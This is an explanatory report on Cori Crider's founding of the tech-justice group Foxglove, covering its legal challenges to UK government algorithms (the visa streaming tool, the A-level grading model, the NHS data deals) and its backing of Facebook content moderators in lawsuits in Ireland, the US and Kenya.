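# Cori Crider and the founding of Foxglove, a legal group for fair technology

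## Why Crider co-founded Foxglove and what she meant by fair technology

Foxglove is a London non-profit that sues governments and large technology companies, and campaigns publicly against them, over how they use technology. Cori Crider, a US-qualified lawyer, started it in 2019 with Martha Dark, who had run operations for campaigning groups, and Rosa Curling, a solicitor. Crider had previously spent twelve years at a human rights organisation, where she worked on Guantánamo Bay, secret detention and drone strikes. She stayed at Foxglove as a director for five years. Foxglove's *Who We Are* gives the group's aim as making "tech fair for everyone".

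Foxglove's main tool is strategic litigation, which means bringing or backing a court case to change a policy or practice for many people, not only to win a remedy for the claimant. A case against a public body is usually a judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the body acted lawfully, not whether it acted wisely. Campaigners can also seek information without going to court by sending a public body a freedom-of-information request under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, though the body may refuse on grounds listed in the Act. Foxglove is a community interest company (CIC), a UK company form for non-charitable social enterprises whose assets must serve a stated community purpose.

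### From Guantánamo to phone data

Crider grew up in a small town south of Dallas and studied at the University of Texas and then at Harvard Law School. After her first year at Harvard she interned at a small human rights group, where she sat in on a meeting in which a Bush administration official defended detaining people at Guantánamo and holding children without charge or trial. Harvard Law School's alumni spotlight *From the American South to Human Rights Work Abroad* dates her choice of career to that meeting. She told the careers site Welcome to the Jungle, in *This is how power is now exercised* (2020), that she phoned the founder of Reprieve, a London organisation that represented detainees, and asked whether she could join if she found a fellowship. She found two, and in 2006 became Reprieve's third Guantánamo lawyer. She directed its counter-terrorism team from 2009 to 2016.

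Crider's years at Reprieve taught her not to treat a judgment as the only thing a case could produce, and no other lesson from that time shaped Foxglove more. By about 2013 Reprieve had helped more than fifty prisoners to leave Guantánamo, only one of them by a judge's order. Crider told Harvard Law School that most of the other cases had succeeded because Reprieve put its clients' stories in the press, which put political pressure on the people in charge. In April 2013, for example, it helped a prisoner to publish an account of his detention in the *New York Times*. These figures don't show how much difference publicity made, since the US government also released hundreds of prisoners whom Reprieve never represented. Crider also said that the hardest part of the job was balancing strategically important projects against the dedication that an individual client deserves. Any group that litigates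 strategically has this problem, because a client may be better off with a quiet settlement when the campaign needs a public ruling.

At first, Crider's clients were people whom the United States had seized, beaten and locked up, and she worked to get them released. Under Barack Obama, people in Yemen and Pakistan who had lost relatives to drone strikes outside any declared war also began to approach Reprieve. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* counts at least 563 strikes during Obama's time in office, ten times the number under George W. Bush. In 2014 Crider was interviewing bereaved families in Yemen, and that March she described some of the best-documented cases in *Killing in the name of algorithms* (2014). One strike killed an imam days after he had preached against Al-Qaeda. Another destroyed a car full of shoppers, including a mother and her ten-year-old daughter.

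Crider wanted to know how the United States chose these targets. As she later explained on the podcast Computer Says Maybe, many of the attacks were "signature strikes", in which the attacker does not know the name of the person it kills. An intelligence agency records where a mobile phone goes and which other phones it is in touch with, and analysts compare the pattern with what they expect of a militant. If the match looks close enough, the phone becomes a target, and the strike kills whoever is carrying it. The analysts rely on the SIM card and its network of contacts, without anything a neighbour could have told them about the owner.

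Crider told Welcome to the Jungle that, according to leaked documents, the administration did not know whom it had killed in the vast majority of strikes outside declared war zones. She cites Michael Hayden, a former head of both the CIA and the National Security Agency, who said "we kill people based on metadata". His remark supports her account of the method but does not show how often the United States relied on it in this secret programme. Her client Faisal bin Ali Jaber, who had lost relatives in a Yemeni village, travelled with Reprieve to Washington and met National Security Council officials. The family received what Crider calls a so-called condolence payment, but no official apology.

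On the podcast she called the targeting process the first automated decision system she had ever encountered. She then looked for others and found the same reasoning in credit scores and in the risk scores that American authorities assigned to prisoners. A refused loan is far less serious than a missile strike, but she saw a similar procedure, in which an institution predicts what a person will do from data about people or phones like theirs and then acts on the prediction.

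Her view of who held power also changed. For a decade she had regarded the national security state as the greatest threat to human rights. Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about mass surveillance made digital rights groups furious with the American and British intelligence agencies, and Crider thought their anger was fair. But she came to believe that some of those groups had paid too little attention to the rise of a handful of Californian companies with as much information about people as any state. She gave this account in 2025 to the host Alix Dunn, a friend whom Foxglove had appointed to its board the year before, and she may have tidied it in hindsight. Earlier sources support at least the part about drones. The 2014 article predates Foxglove by five years, and in *When Data Kills* (2018), a talk to software developers, Crider argued that the misuse of mass surveillance data had led to the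 deaths of innocent people.

Crider had decided to leave Reprieve by 2016, when she stopped directing its counter-terrorism team, but she kept one last case, that of the Belhajs, a Libyan family. Britain had played a part in their rendition, their secret transfer outside any legal process to Libya and to torture. In May 2018 the Prime Minister, Theresa May, apologised for the UK's role, and Crider "finally cut the cord and left". In those two years she also worked as a freelance journalist and, according to Lawfare's *Cori Crider*, consulted on what mass data analysis meant for human rights. In 2019 she presented a documentary about artificial intelligence for Al Jazeera English.

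### The conferences, and a company

The drone cases gave Crider a subject, but the push to start an organisation came partly from irritation. She had begun to attend conferences on digital ethics, often led by executives and engineers from the industry, and found them out of touch and too fond of consensus. In a late 2020 interview with Josh Gabert-Doyon for the British site Novara Media, she remembered thinking, "Someone just needs to sue these people." Five years later she told Computer Says Maybe much the same story, this time summing up the speakers' attitude as a belief that three rich men in hoodies could manage the rest of the world.

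Crider says she would never have started Foxglove without Dark. The two had met at Reprieve, where Dark was head of operations. Dark had also been chief operating officer of Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. Crider describes herself as good at seeing problems and Dark as good at listing the twenty things somebody would have to do about them. They began to discuss the idea in January 2019, with a concept note and no money. The entry for *Foxglove Legal Community Interest Company* at Companies House, the UK's company register, gives its date of incorporation as 14 June 2019. The entry classes the company's business under solicitors, public relations and communications, and general public administration, which fits an organisation that meant from the start to argue its cases outside court as well as inside.

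Accounts differ on whether Foxglove had two founders or three. Novara Media named Crider and Dark, and in the same month Crider called Dark "my co-founder" in Welcome to the Jungle, without mentioning anyone else. Dark later told the European AI Fund, a grant-maker, in its *Interview with Martha Dark, Foxglove*, that "Cori, Rosa and I" had founded the group, and Foxglove's profile *Cori Crider* also gives three founders. The company's list of officers explains most of the difference. All three women became directors on 14 June 2019, but Rosa Curling resigned on 19 July and, according to Companies House, returned as a director on 3 March 2021. Journalists who visited in 2020 therefore found two directors, and that August the group said it had two staff. Curling had already worked on drone and kidnapping cases, some of them jointly with Crider. Three is the better count, although Crider and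 Dark ran the organisation without her for most of its first two years.

Work began quickly. On 29 October 2019, news broke of a legal challenge to an algorithm at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. UK Human Rights Blog's *Rise of the algorithms* (2019) described the challenge as the first known case of its kind in the country.

### Fairness as a question of power

In machine learning research, "fairness" usually means a statistical property of a model, such as making errors equally often for different groups of people. Crider and her colleagues used the word more broadly, to cover discrimination but also who gains from a technology and who decides to use it. On this view, a tool for sorting visa applications could treat every nationality alike and still be unfair if applicants did not know it existed.

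Crider started from a concern about power, which now takes the form of technology. In *Why I'm so keen to talk to Facebook content moderators*, a 2020 post, she wrote of "new centres of unaccountable power" growing up around digital technology, which also gave states and large companies new ways to misuse the power they already had. Foxglove therefore takes on two kinds of opponent that lawyers normally keep apart, the state, which is subject to judicial review, and private companies, which mostly are not. None of this means that technology is bad in itself. Dark told the European AI Fund that anyone could see the benefits of the past twenty years of advances, but she objected to how unequally people shared in them and how much wealth and power a few parties could amass at everyone else's expense.

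Crider also claimed that officials use technology to make political choices look technical. Somebody has to decide what a system should predict, which records it will use and whose mistakes are tolerable. Once the system is running, its output looks like calculation, and officials can attribute the decision to the computer. Crider compared Foxglove's cases to the scene in *The Wizard of Oz* where the curtain opens: "it's not the computer, it's the guy with a hand crank." If she is right, people with no training in statistics are entitled to argue about an algorithm, because much of the dispute is about policy. According to the European AI Fund, one of Foxglove's aims is to break down the belief that AI is a matter for technical experts alone.

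The comparison to a person working a machine from behind a curtain fits some systems better than others. In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law*, Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, takes up the writer James Williams's argument that the harm in digital systems often comes from many parts interacting rather than from any one person's decision. Sales observes that there is often no one to blame, which poses particular problems for legal analysis. Crider's answer is easiest to make for government, her first target, because a ministry that adopts a scoring tool has made a decision that a court can review, however tangled the tool's workings. A claimant has much more to prove against a social network that spreads hatred through the combined behaviour of its ranking software, its advertisers and its millions of users.

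If the choices are political, the public should have a say in them before the system goes live. Dark said the long-term question was "whether these systems should be used at all, and on what terms". She and Crider pointed to Amsterdam and Helsinki, which had set up public registers of the algorithms their city governments used, and wanted every public authority in the UK to do the same. Crider told Novara Media that transparency was only the beginning of the conversation about justice.

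It is less clear how much say people should have. Novara Media wrote of technologies receiving "prior consent", while Dark has asked that public bodies engage the affected communities and consult them meaningfully. A ministry can consult people and then overrule them, whereas requiring their consent would give them a veto and would need a procedure for deciding whose consent counts. A register is weaker than either, since it only informs people about a system. In *Areas of Work*, Foxglove later set out the more modest and practical aims of stricter rules about when and how governments can use algorithms and stronger protection for the people those algorithms might harm.

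### Why sue

Crider thinks companies have zero incentive to comply with voluntary ethics codes. When she consulted for a time at Amnesty International, colleagues would bring up the principles on business and human rights that the United Nations endorsed in 2011, which set out what companies ought to do but carry no penalty. She told Computer Says Maybe that her reply was "I like laws with cops." A campaigner who tells a company that it has broken its own code has nothing to threaten it with, while a court can order the company to stop. Codes still have some advantages, since a company can adopt one years before a parliament passes a statute, and a code can cover conduct that no law yet forbids. Crider's objection is strongest where good conduct would cost the company money, which is also where a code is most likely to fail.

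Crider's experience at Reprieve is relevant here because a lawsuit can have effects well before a judge rules. Filing for judicial review obliges a government department to justify its decision and disclose evidence, whereas Crider complained in 2020 that departments felt perfectly able to ignore freedom-of-information requests. The disclosed papers give journalists a story that puts pressure on ministers, who may prefer to drop a policy rather than defend it in public for a year. On this reasoning, even a case that the claimant would have lost can be worth bringing, because it makes the conduct more expensive for the defendant and changes what the public thinks of it. However, a defeat in court can set a precedent that upholds the practice, and the claimant bears much of the strain whatever the outcome.

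The obvious objection to the plan is that courts judge legality, not fairness. In a judicial review, a judge can find that a ministry exceeded its powers, discriminated unlawfully or failed to follow a proper procedure. The judge cannot strike down a system because it concentrates power, and can do so for a lack of public consultation only if the law required it. A ministry that loses may be free to correct the legal fault and make much the same decision again.

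At Reprieve, Crider says, her team almost never relied on human rights law, because it tended to lose. With conservative judges, she found it better to talk about Magna Carta, habeas corpus and the common law than about international standards, an approach she credits to a speech by the barrister Dinah Rose called "Beef and Liberty". The same approach suits a campaign about algorithms. The lawyer starts from a complaint about power, looks for an ordinary legal rule the defendant has broken, and argues that in court. The drawback is that the winning argument may differ from the reason for bringing the case, so a separate public campaign has to make the complaint about power.

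Foxglove concedes much of this. It says it goes to court because existing justice systems can still hold power to account "for all their flaws", but adds that it is "keenly aware this approach is not right for every problem". Dark told the European AI Fund that the law can help change the balance between technology companies and citizens, but that much of the change would have to come from political action and a popular mass movement. The limits of litigation are clearest when the aim is to give people a say in advance, because a court normally reviews a system after a public body has decided to use it. A general right to be asked first would have to come from politicians and officials, and Foxglove counts seeking change from them as part of its job.

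## How Foxglove used information requests, court claims and publicity against government

### From an information request to a concession

Foxglove had to find out that a government system existed before it could dispute its fairness. The Home Office had used an algorithm to sort visa applications since 2015, but Dark told the European AI Fund that nobody knew about it until 2019.

Once Foxglove knew of a system, it usually asked for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The public body has twenty working days to reply. If it refuses, for instance to protect a company's commercial interests, or if the documents suggest that it has broken the law, the claimant's lawyers can send a pre-action letter. This sets out the claim and invites the body to concede before a case is filed. The body normally has two weeks to answer. If it does not concede, the claimant files for judicial review,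 no later than three months after the disputed decision, and a judge decides whether the case is arguable enough for a full hearing.

The duty of candour requires a public body to disclose evidence in a judicial review, including facts that damage its own case. Crider told Novara Media that this made judicial review "much more useful" than information requests. Someone making a request has to guess what a department holds and then argue about each exemption, whereas in a judicial review the department has to produce the evidence. But a claimant needs an arguable legal ground from the start and usually risks paying the other side's costs, while anyone can make an information request for free. Foxglove needed both, since a request could supply the first evidence for a claim.

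Foxglove sought publicity alongside its legal work. In 2020 the government gave way three times before a judge had heard the case, each time at a different stage of the process.

### The NHS data contracts

On 28 March 2020, days into the first lockdown, the government announced a Covid-19 datastore that would pool health data to track the epidemic. Companies involved included Amazon, Microsoft, Google, the British AI firm Faculty, and Palantir, an American data-analysis company known for its work for the CIA and US immigration enforcement. According to Foxglove's *BREAKTHROUGH*, the group asked for details of the agreements on 3 April, and on 15 April the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Freedom of Information Act, relaxed the transparency rules for the length of the pandemic. An ordinary complaint about delay therefore looked unlikely to succeed.

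On 7 May Foxglove joined the news site openDemocracy in a legal challenge. A week later the government replied that it was still weighing the public interest in transparency against the companies' commercial interests. Foxglove said on 18 May that it was preparing to go to court, and by the next day more than 10,000 people had signed up to support the campaign. The government released the contracts on 5 June, hours before openDemocracy was due to file its claim.

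The original terms gave firms including Faculty and Palantir more than the public knew, according to openDemocracy's *Under pressure, UK government releases NHS COVID data deals with big tech*. The firms received intellectual property rights in what they built, and could train their models on the work and profit from it. Faculty was earning more than £1 million, while Palantir was reportedly charging £1. Government lawyers said a later amendment to Faculty's contract had fixed the intellectual property problem, but they did not release it. The amendment came after Foxglove's request, which suggests but does not prove that the request prompted it. The government also held back its data protection impact assessments, the written checks of privacy risk that the law requires for such projects, but said it would publish them that day.

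The threat of a claim had led to the release of documents, but no court had ruled on whether the deals were lawful. Two weeks later, experts warned in openDemocracy's *Fresh concerns over privacy and profit in NHS COVID data deals* that outsiders might still be able to identify patients from the data.

The June release left Palantir's work with the NHS in place, although Novara Media wrote in late 2020 that Foxglove had halted a data-sharing agreement between the two. In early 2021, after the health service gave Palantir a longer contract, openDemocracy brought a second claim with Foxglove's help. The claim ended with a government promise to consult. Foxglove said at the time that the government had agreed it could not let Palantir use NHS data for other purposes "without asking the public first", and Dark later described the result in the same way. No contract was cancelled, and ministers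 kept the final decision. Foxglove acknowledges in *Our impact and success* that Palantir went on to win a £330 million contract for a permanent NHS data platform. Foxglove has since disputed NHS England's claims about the platform's benefits, and the UK's statistics watchdog has opened an investigation into how NHS England used its figures.

A related campaign in 2021 opposed a plan to collect patients' records from GPs (family doctors) in a central database. Dark credited a coalition of non-profits and an MP with forcing a pause. Foxglove's later summary says the government had to "drop" the plan, but "pause" is more accurate because the government withdrew the start date without giving up the aim.

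### The visa-sorting tool

Foxglove worked with the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), an immigration law charity, on a court challenge to a Home Office system that rated each visa application red, amber or green. The department called it a streaming tool and insisted that a human caseworker always made the decision. According to a Digital Freedom Fund (2020) case study, the two groups spent a long time extracting information before the claim, and learned that the tool used nationality and appeared to send some nationalities straight to red. JCWI filed for judicial review in June 2020.

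UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) gives the fullest account of what emerged. The Home Secretary confirmed in a letter to Foxglove that nationality was one of the relevant factors. The department kept a list of suspect nationalities and automatically gave a red rating to anyone who held one. A caseworker had to spend longer on a red application and justify any approval to a more senior officer. Officials approved about 99.5% of green applications and 48.59% of red ones.

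That gap does not prove that the tool influenced decisions, since it would also appear if the tool had correctly picked out the weaker applications. Because of an exception in the law, JCWI needed to show that the rating itself pushed caseworkers towards refusal. Direct discrimination on grounds of nationality normally breaches the Equality Act 2010, but ministers may authorise officials to examine some nationalities' applications more rigorously, and the Home Office relied on such an authorisation. Foxglove answered that the tool went beyond extra scrutiny, because a caseworker who saw a red rating would give more weight to whatever counted against the applicant. It cited a 2017 report in which the government's immigration inspector had called the tool a "de facto decision-making tool".

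JCWI also argued that the tool was irrational, a ground on which a court can strike down a decision that makes no sense on its own terms. A nationality could be added to the suspect list after accumulating "adverse events", which included overstaying a visa and working without permission, but also having an application refused.

An invented example shows the problem. Countries A and B each send 1,000 applicants a year, and a nationality goes on the list when it has more than 150 adverse events. In the first year caseworkers refuse 100 people from each country. Sixty visitors from A overstay, which brings its total to 160 adverse events and puts it on the list. Forty visitors from B overstay, so B has 140 and stays off. In the second year every applicant from A starts with a red rating, and caseworkers refuse 300 of them. Even if every visitor from A goes home on time, the 300 refusals keep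 A on the list.

The Home Office never revealed its real thresholds or weights. Even with the loop, the 200 extra refusals could be correct, since closer checks may catch more false applications. The fault is in counting refusals that result from suspicion as new grounds for suspicion. Leaving refusals out of the count would fix this.

On 3 August the government's lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool from 7 August, "pending a redesign". In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Home Office drops ‘racist’ visa algorithm* (2020), they said that the redesign did not mean the Home Secretary accepted the allegations, and that the timing was practical because few people were applying for visas during the pandemic. Nationality would play no part in the interim system, and the department promised equality and data protection assessments and a new process by 30 October. According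 to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*, JCWI had asked the court to halt the tool until a full review. It got roughly that, but not the list of nationalities or the workings of the algorithm, which the Home Office might have had to disclose if the case had continued.

### The A-level grades

Foxglove's next case moved much faster. In March, the government had cancelled the summer's school exams, so Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, had to find another way to award grades. It asked teachers for the grade each student would probably have achieved and a ranking of the students in each subject. It did not want to use the teachers' grades unchanged. Ofqual calculated in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) that these grades would have raised the share of A* grades at A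 level, the school-leaving exams that decide most university places, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year.

In larger classes, Ofqual's model replaced the teachers' grades altogether. It took the spread of the school's grades in the subject over the previous three years, adjusted it if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than past students, and assigned the resulting grades in the teachers' rank order. For example, suppose 10% of a school's past students got an A, 40% a B and the rest a C. A new class of twenty with a similar record would get two As, eight Bs and ten Cs. If the teacher thought five students deserved an A, those ranked third, fourth and fifth would get a B instead. No student could get an A*, however good, because no past student had got one.

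Small classes were treated differently because past results are a poor guide to how a handful of students will do. In classes of five or fewer, the teachers' grades stood. In classes of between five and fifteen, the model combined teachers' grades with past results, giving more weight to the teachers as numbers fell. Teachers had mostly graded generously, so students in small classes kept more of the benefit, and private schools have more small classes. Ofqual said its analysis had found no evidence of bias. Its chair, Roger Taylor, later argued in a letter to MPs, reported in Civil Service World's *A-Level row*, that the model had reduced private schools' relative advantage overall. Both sides may have been right, since private schools could gain from the small-class rule and still have gained more from unadjusted teachers' grades.

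Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old at a comprehensive school in west London, objected to the algorithm before he had his results. On 12 August, the day after Scotland abandoned a similar system, Foxglove announced that it had sent Ofqual a legal letter on his behalf, under the slogan "Grade the student, not the school". Statewatch republished the announcement, in which Crider said that the algorithm deserved "an F for unfairness". Ofqual insisted the same day, in its *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020), that its approach was the fairest available.

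Results came out on 13 August, and 39.1% of grades were lower than the teachers had recommended. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teachers' assessment, but a student can lose a university place over one grade. Parfitt-Ford's lawyers sent a full pre-action letter the next day. According to Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual's exam algorithm* (2020), they argued that the model conflicted with Ofqual's statutory objectives, produced irrational and arbitrary results, and broke data protection rules on profiling and automated decisions. Ofqual could have replied that no computer had decided alone, because teachers' judgments contributed to every grade, but no court considered the point.

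On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave every student the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor (2020) apologised for the anguish the approach had caused, the burden that appeals would have placed on teachers and the damage to public confidence. Parfitt-Ford had brought the challenge for other students, since he had done well under the model himself.

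Parfitt-Ford never had to file a claim, and Ofqual published its technical account itself on results day, so Novara Media cannot be right to credit judicial review with uncovering how the model worked. Foxglove's letter was also only one of several pressures on ministers. Teenagers were chanting "fuck the algorithm" outside government offices, and more than 250,000 people signed Parfitt-Ford's petition. FE Week's *Legal action threat over A-level results fiasco* reported that the equality regulator had warned it might intervene and that the Good Law Project, another campaigning legal group, was preparing its own challenge. Greater Manchester's combined authority sent a separate pre-action letter on the day of the reversal. The government's position was also collapsing independently of the legal threats. Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests* recalls that the education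 secretary ruled out a U-turn on the same day that Ofqual published guidance on appeals and withdrew it within hours.

In *Exam Results 2020*, an internal note written a week later, MacNamara (2020), a senior Cabinet Office official, made a first attempt to explain the failure. She blamed the early decision to put preventing grade inflation first, weak scrutiny of the model, and the treatment of strong students at weak schools. An exam board had warned the education department about those students on 31 July, estimating that there were 400 to 4,000 of them, and officials had left the problem to appeals. MacNamara did not list the legal letters as a cause, though she was explaining why the model failed more than why ministers gave in when they did. The reversal would probably have come without Foxglove. Foxglove claimed the victory in the title of *We put a stop to the A Level grading algorithm!*,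 but in the text it also credited petitions and "national disgust".

### Concessions, a defeat and a case without a known result

The barristers in the visa case called it the first known successful legal challenge to an algorithmic decision-making system. It stopped the tool but set no precedent, because only a court's reasoning binds later courts. Another department with a similar tool could still decide to fight, despite the Home Office's retreat. On 11 August 2020, eight days after the Home Office's letter, the Court of Appeal did set a precedent in a case that Foxglove did not bring, *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*. It ruled that the police force had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. Lawyers can cite that ruling against other public bodies.

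Foxglove sometimes blurs the difference between a concession and a court ruling. It says that a later case about a data centre in Buckinghamshire "established a precedent" on environmental safeguards, although the government conceded days before the hearing. A concession like that may still deter ministers, and it helps the people affected sooner than an appeal would. Visa applicants in August 2020, for example, benefited more from a quick end to the red ratings than they would have from a ruling two years later. But conceding lets the government decide which cases reach judgment, and it has good reason to settle the ones it expects to lose.

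Foxglove supported The Citizens, a campaign group, in a challenge to ministers' use of private and disappearing messages, such as those on WhatsApp, for official business. The claimants said the practice would destroy records that the public had a right to see. The government did not settle, and in April 2022 the High Court dismissed the claim, ruling that neither the Public Records Act 1958 nor the government's internal policies made the practice unlawful. Dark wrote in her account for the funder Luminate that Foxglove had "yet to lose a case against the government over a discriminatory algorithm". This was accurate but narrow, because it left out the WhatsApp case, which was not about an algorithm, and counted settlements as wins.

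The challenge over benefit fraud ran into trouble at an earlier stage. Foxglove supported the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People against an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions, which they said singled out disabled people for fraud investigations. Dark told the European AI Fund that the department had repeatedly refused to explain how the system worked. The method is weakest here because the duty of candour helps most once a claimant has an arguable case, which is hard to build when a department discloses nothing. Foxglove's summary of its successes and continuing work, which runs into 2026, lists no ruling or concession in this challenge.

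### Public registers

Crider wanted UK authorities to copy the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers because, if officials had to publish details of their algorithms, campaigners would not need a lawsuit to learn the basics.

The UK's version is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template on which a public body describes a tool, the data it uses and how people are involved in the decision. It was voluntary when Dark welcomed it in about 2022. In 2024 the government made it compulsory, through policy rather than statute, for central departments and then for some agencies that deal directly with the public. It remained voluntary for councils and police forces, and officials could withhold sensitive details. Departments were slow to comply, and in January 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records.

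Even a complete register would have met only part of Crider's demand, since she saw transparency as a first step. The A-level case supports her view. Ofqual published its method in detail, but not until the day students received their grades. By then, only the people deciding whether to scrap the results could still act on it. A register would give the public a say only if authorities published each entry before switching the system on and were willing to drop the plan if people objected.

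## Why Foxglove backed technology workers against their companies

Judicial review and information requests rarely apply to private companies, so Foxglove needed another way to put pressure on Facebook or Amazon, and Crider turned to the companies' own workers. In July 2019, a month after Foxglove became a company, she met a former Facebook content moderator, whose job had been to review posts, images and videos and remove those that broke the platform's rules. She recognised signs of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) that she had seen in her Guantánamo clients. The moderator introduced her to others, and by early 2021 she had spoken to more than seventy.

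### Crider's case for worker power

Crider's argument begins with how much human work the platforms need. She told Welcome to the Jungle that Facebook would not exist without its 35,000 moderators, and that its leaders encouraged a myth of a "magical technical system". Few users who believed the myth would ask who was doing the work or how the company treated those workers.

She then argued that the companies keep these workers at a distance and apart from one another. Many moderators are employed by outsourcing companies, which do the platform's work under contract. If a moderator falls ill, the platform can say it never employed her. Most also sign a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them to talk about the job. Crider said Facebook's moderators could not even tell their families what they did. Moderators told her their employers did not let them keep a copy of the agreement, and after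 eighteen months of interviews she still did not have one. She thought fear of speaking was the biggest obstacle to organising.

Crider reasoned that if moderators could speak and organise, they could restrain the company from inside, because it cannot run a usable news feed without them. Dark told the European AI Fund that all three founders had seen worker power as "a major strategic check" on the platforms.

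Crider also thought nobody else was doing this work. Journalists had exposed conditions at several moderation sites, but she saw no sustained follow-up by human rights groups or trade unions. Public debate was mostly about which posts a platform should remove, and largely ignored the people who removed them. Unions were absent from most of these workplaces, and outsourced staff who fear breaking a secrecy agreement are hard to recruit. Crider believed moderators needed unions but expected organizing them to take a long time, and a lawsuit could bring some of them together sooner.

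The argument is weaker for a single office of moderators, where a dispute usually starts, because Facebook can do without any one office even if it cannot do without moderators altogether. Better conditions would also not necessarily give the public more control over a platform. Crider hoped that workers who were free to speak would also object to what the platform did to its users, but a company could pay its moderators well and still spread harmful material.

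### What the moderators described

Moderators told Crider that they had to review hundreds of items a day, some showing beheadings or child abuse, and that some sites required 98% of the decisions supervisors checked to be correct. Crider wrote that a moderator who took a ten-minute break after a particularly disturbing video could be penalized.

Many of the people she interviewed had flashbacks and nightmares. One could not walk down a street without imagining the heads of passers-by exploding. Another had spent so long watching child abuse that they no longer trusted male relatives to look after their child. For help, moderators had "wellness coaches", who offered breathing exercises but whose contracts barred them from giving medical care. A couple of coaches told Foxglove that managers wanted to know which moderators came to see them and what the moderators talked about. In January 2020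 Foxglove learned that Accenture, one of Facebook's largest outsourcing companies, was asking moderators to sign a form acknowledging that the work could cause PTSD.

These accounts came from workers who chose to talk to a group that was preparing lawsuits. Workers who had suffered most had the most reason to come forward, so the interviews cannot show how common PTSD is among moderators. They are better evidence of rules that applied to whole sites, such as the targets and the limits on what coaches could do. The Accenture form also suggests that at least one employer took the risk of PTSD seriously enough to ask for a signature.

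Facebook gave a different account in The Irish Times' *Facebook facing up to 12 lawsuits over ‘disturbing content’*, saying that reviewing some content "can sometimes be difficult" and that moderators received several weeks of training and "extensive psychological support". Facebook and Crider disagreed partly over what counts as support. The company could point to the coaches, but Crider thought that an injured worker needed a psychiatrist or psychologist.

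### The Irish claims and the American settlement

In December 2019 Chris Gray, a 53-year-old former moderator, sued Facebook Ireland and the outsourcing company CPL Solutions in the Irish High Court. Gray said constant exposure to videos of executions, lethal beatings, child exploitation and animal cruelty had left him argumentative, over-sensitive and at times aggressive. Foxglove worked with the lawyers for other moderators who were preparing claims, including at least two whom Facebook employed directly. CPL had previously said it cared "deeply" about its employees and gave them extensive training.

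The moderators brought personal injury claims. An employer owes its workers a duty of care and must take reasonable steps to protect them from foreseeable harm. Outsourced moderators argued that Facebook shared this responsibility because it ultimately controlled their work. The defendants deny the claims. Moderators from other countries also sued in Dublin because Facebook has its European headquarters there. Business Post's *Facebook moderators from across Europe bring first legal actions* reported on one from Barcelona, who sued both Facebook and CCC Barcelona Digital, an outsourcing company owned by Canada's Telus.

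By 2025 there were about thirty cases, and the outsourcing companies in Germany and Spain had asked the High Court to rule that three of them should not be heard in Ireland. An EU regulation lets a claimant sue companies from several member states together in one company's home court, but only if the claims are so closely connected that separate trials might produce irreconcilable judgments. In April 2025 Mr Justice Conleth Bradley found that the three moderators had not shown such a connection, as The Irish Times' *Facebook content moderators cannot sue for psychological injuries in Ireland, court rules* (2025) reported. They sought permission to appeal. Decisis' *Claims against content moderation contractors dismissed due to lack of jurisdiction* describes the ruling as one about the contractors, so outsourcing may have split one injury claim into two, with a moderator having to sue an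 employer in Spain or Germany and Meta, Facebook's parent company, in Dublin.

The ruling is the latest known decision in the litigation, and it does not directly bind the other 27 cases. In about twenty of the thirty cases, the co-defendant is in Ireland, as CPL is. Almost seven years after Gray sued, no known judgment has settled whether Facebook or its contractors are liable for a moderator's injuries.

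American moderators got money much sooner, in a case that Foxglove did not bring. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm sued Facebook in California in 2018, and its lawyer Steven Williams describes the case in *Three Brave Content Moderators Take On Facebook On Behalf Of Thousands*. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had acknowledged the problem in a post, which made him an important witness. Williams says Zuckerberg did not want to testify under oath. Facebook asked for settlement talks and agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million. The court gave final approval in 2021, when the settlement covered more than 14,000 people in four states. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Scarred Facebook moderators to get $52M for mental health*, each moderator could receive $1,000 for medical screening and more if they needed treatment. Facebook also promised on-site coaching and tools that gave moderators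 more control over how they viewed images.

Crider welcomed the settlement as proof that Facebook bore some responsibility for outsourced workers, but she called the sum "peanuts" and the workplace reforms insufficient. Divided equally, the $52 million would come to about $3,700 a person before legal fees, which is little for someone who may need years of treatment. More coaching was also unlikely to satisfy her, because she thought coaches were already standing in for doctors. The deal also did not cover moderators outside the United States. She preferred the Irish route because a court there would assess each worker's injury individually, which she expected to show greater harm. She may have been right about the value of a successful claim, but the Irish claimants are not known to have won any compensation, while the American workers received some.

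Besides damages, Crider wanted the Irish litigation to make moderators' work visible and to weaken their secrecy agreements. Foxglove campaigned for the same ends outside court. In late January 2021 it secured a meeting at which moderators could tell Leo Varadkar, Ireland's deputy prime minister, how the work had harmed them. It also helped moderators tell their stories in the Irish parliament. Politicians could change the law for workers who had never sued, though they could not award the moderators compensation. Each public appearance also made it easier for the next moderator to speak.

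### Daniel Motaung and the Nairobi moderators

Foxglove next supported a case in Kenya, where an outsourcing company called Sama ran Facebook's moderation centre for East Africa. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated there, said that Sama dismissed him for raising safety concerns and trying to start a union. In May 2022 he sued Meta and Sama in Kenya's labour court, represented by the Kenyan lawyer Mercy Mutemi and her firm, Nzili and Sumbi Advocates. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* lists the allegations, which include human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union-busting. A month after he sued, lawyers for Facebook and Sama asked the court to stop Motaung talking about the case, saying his press interviews might prejudice it. About eighty non-profits publicly supported him.

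Meta argued that a Kenyan court could not hear a claim against it because it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland and had not employed Motaung. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case. He accepted that the company offered its products to the Kenyan public for profit and earned advertising revenue there.

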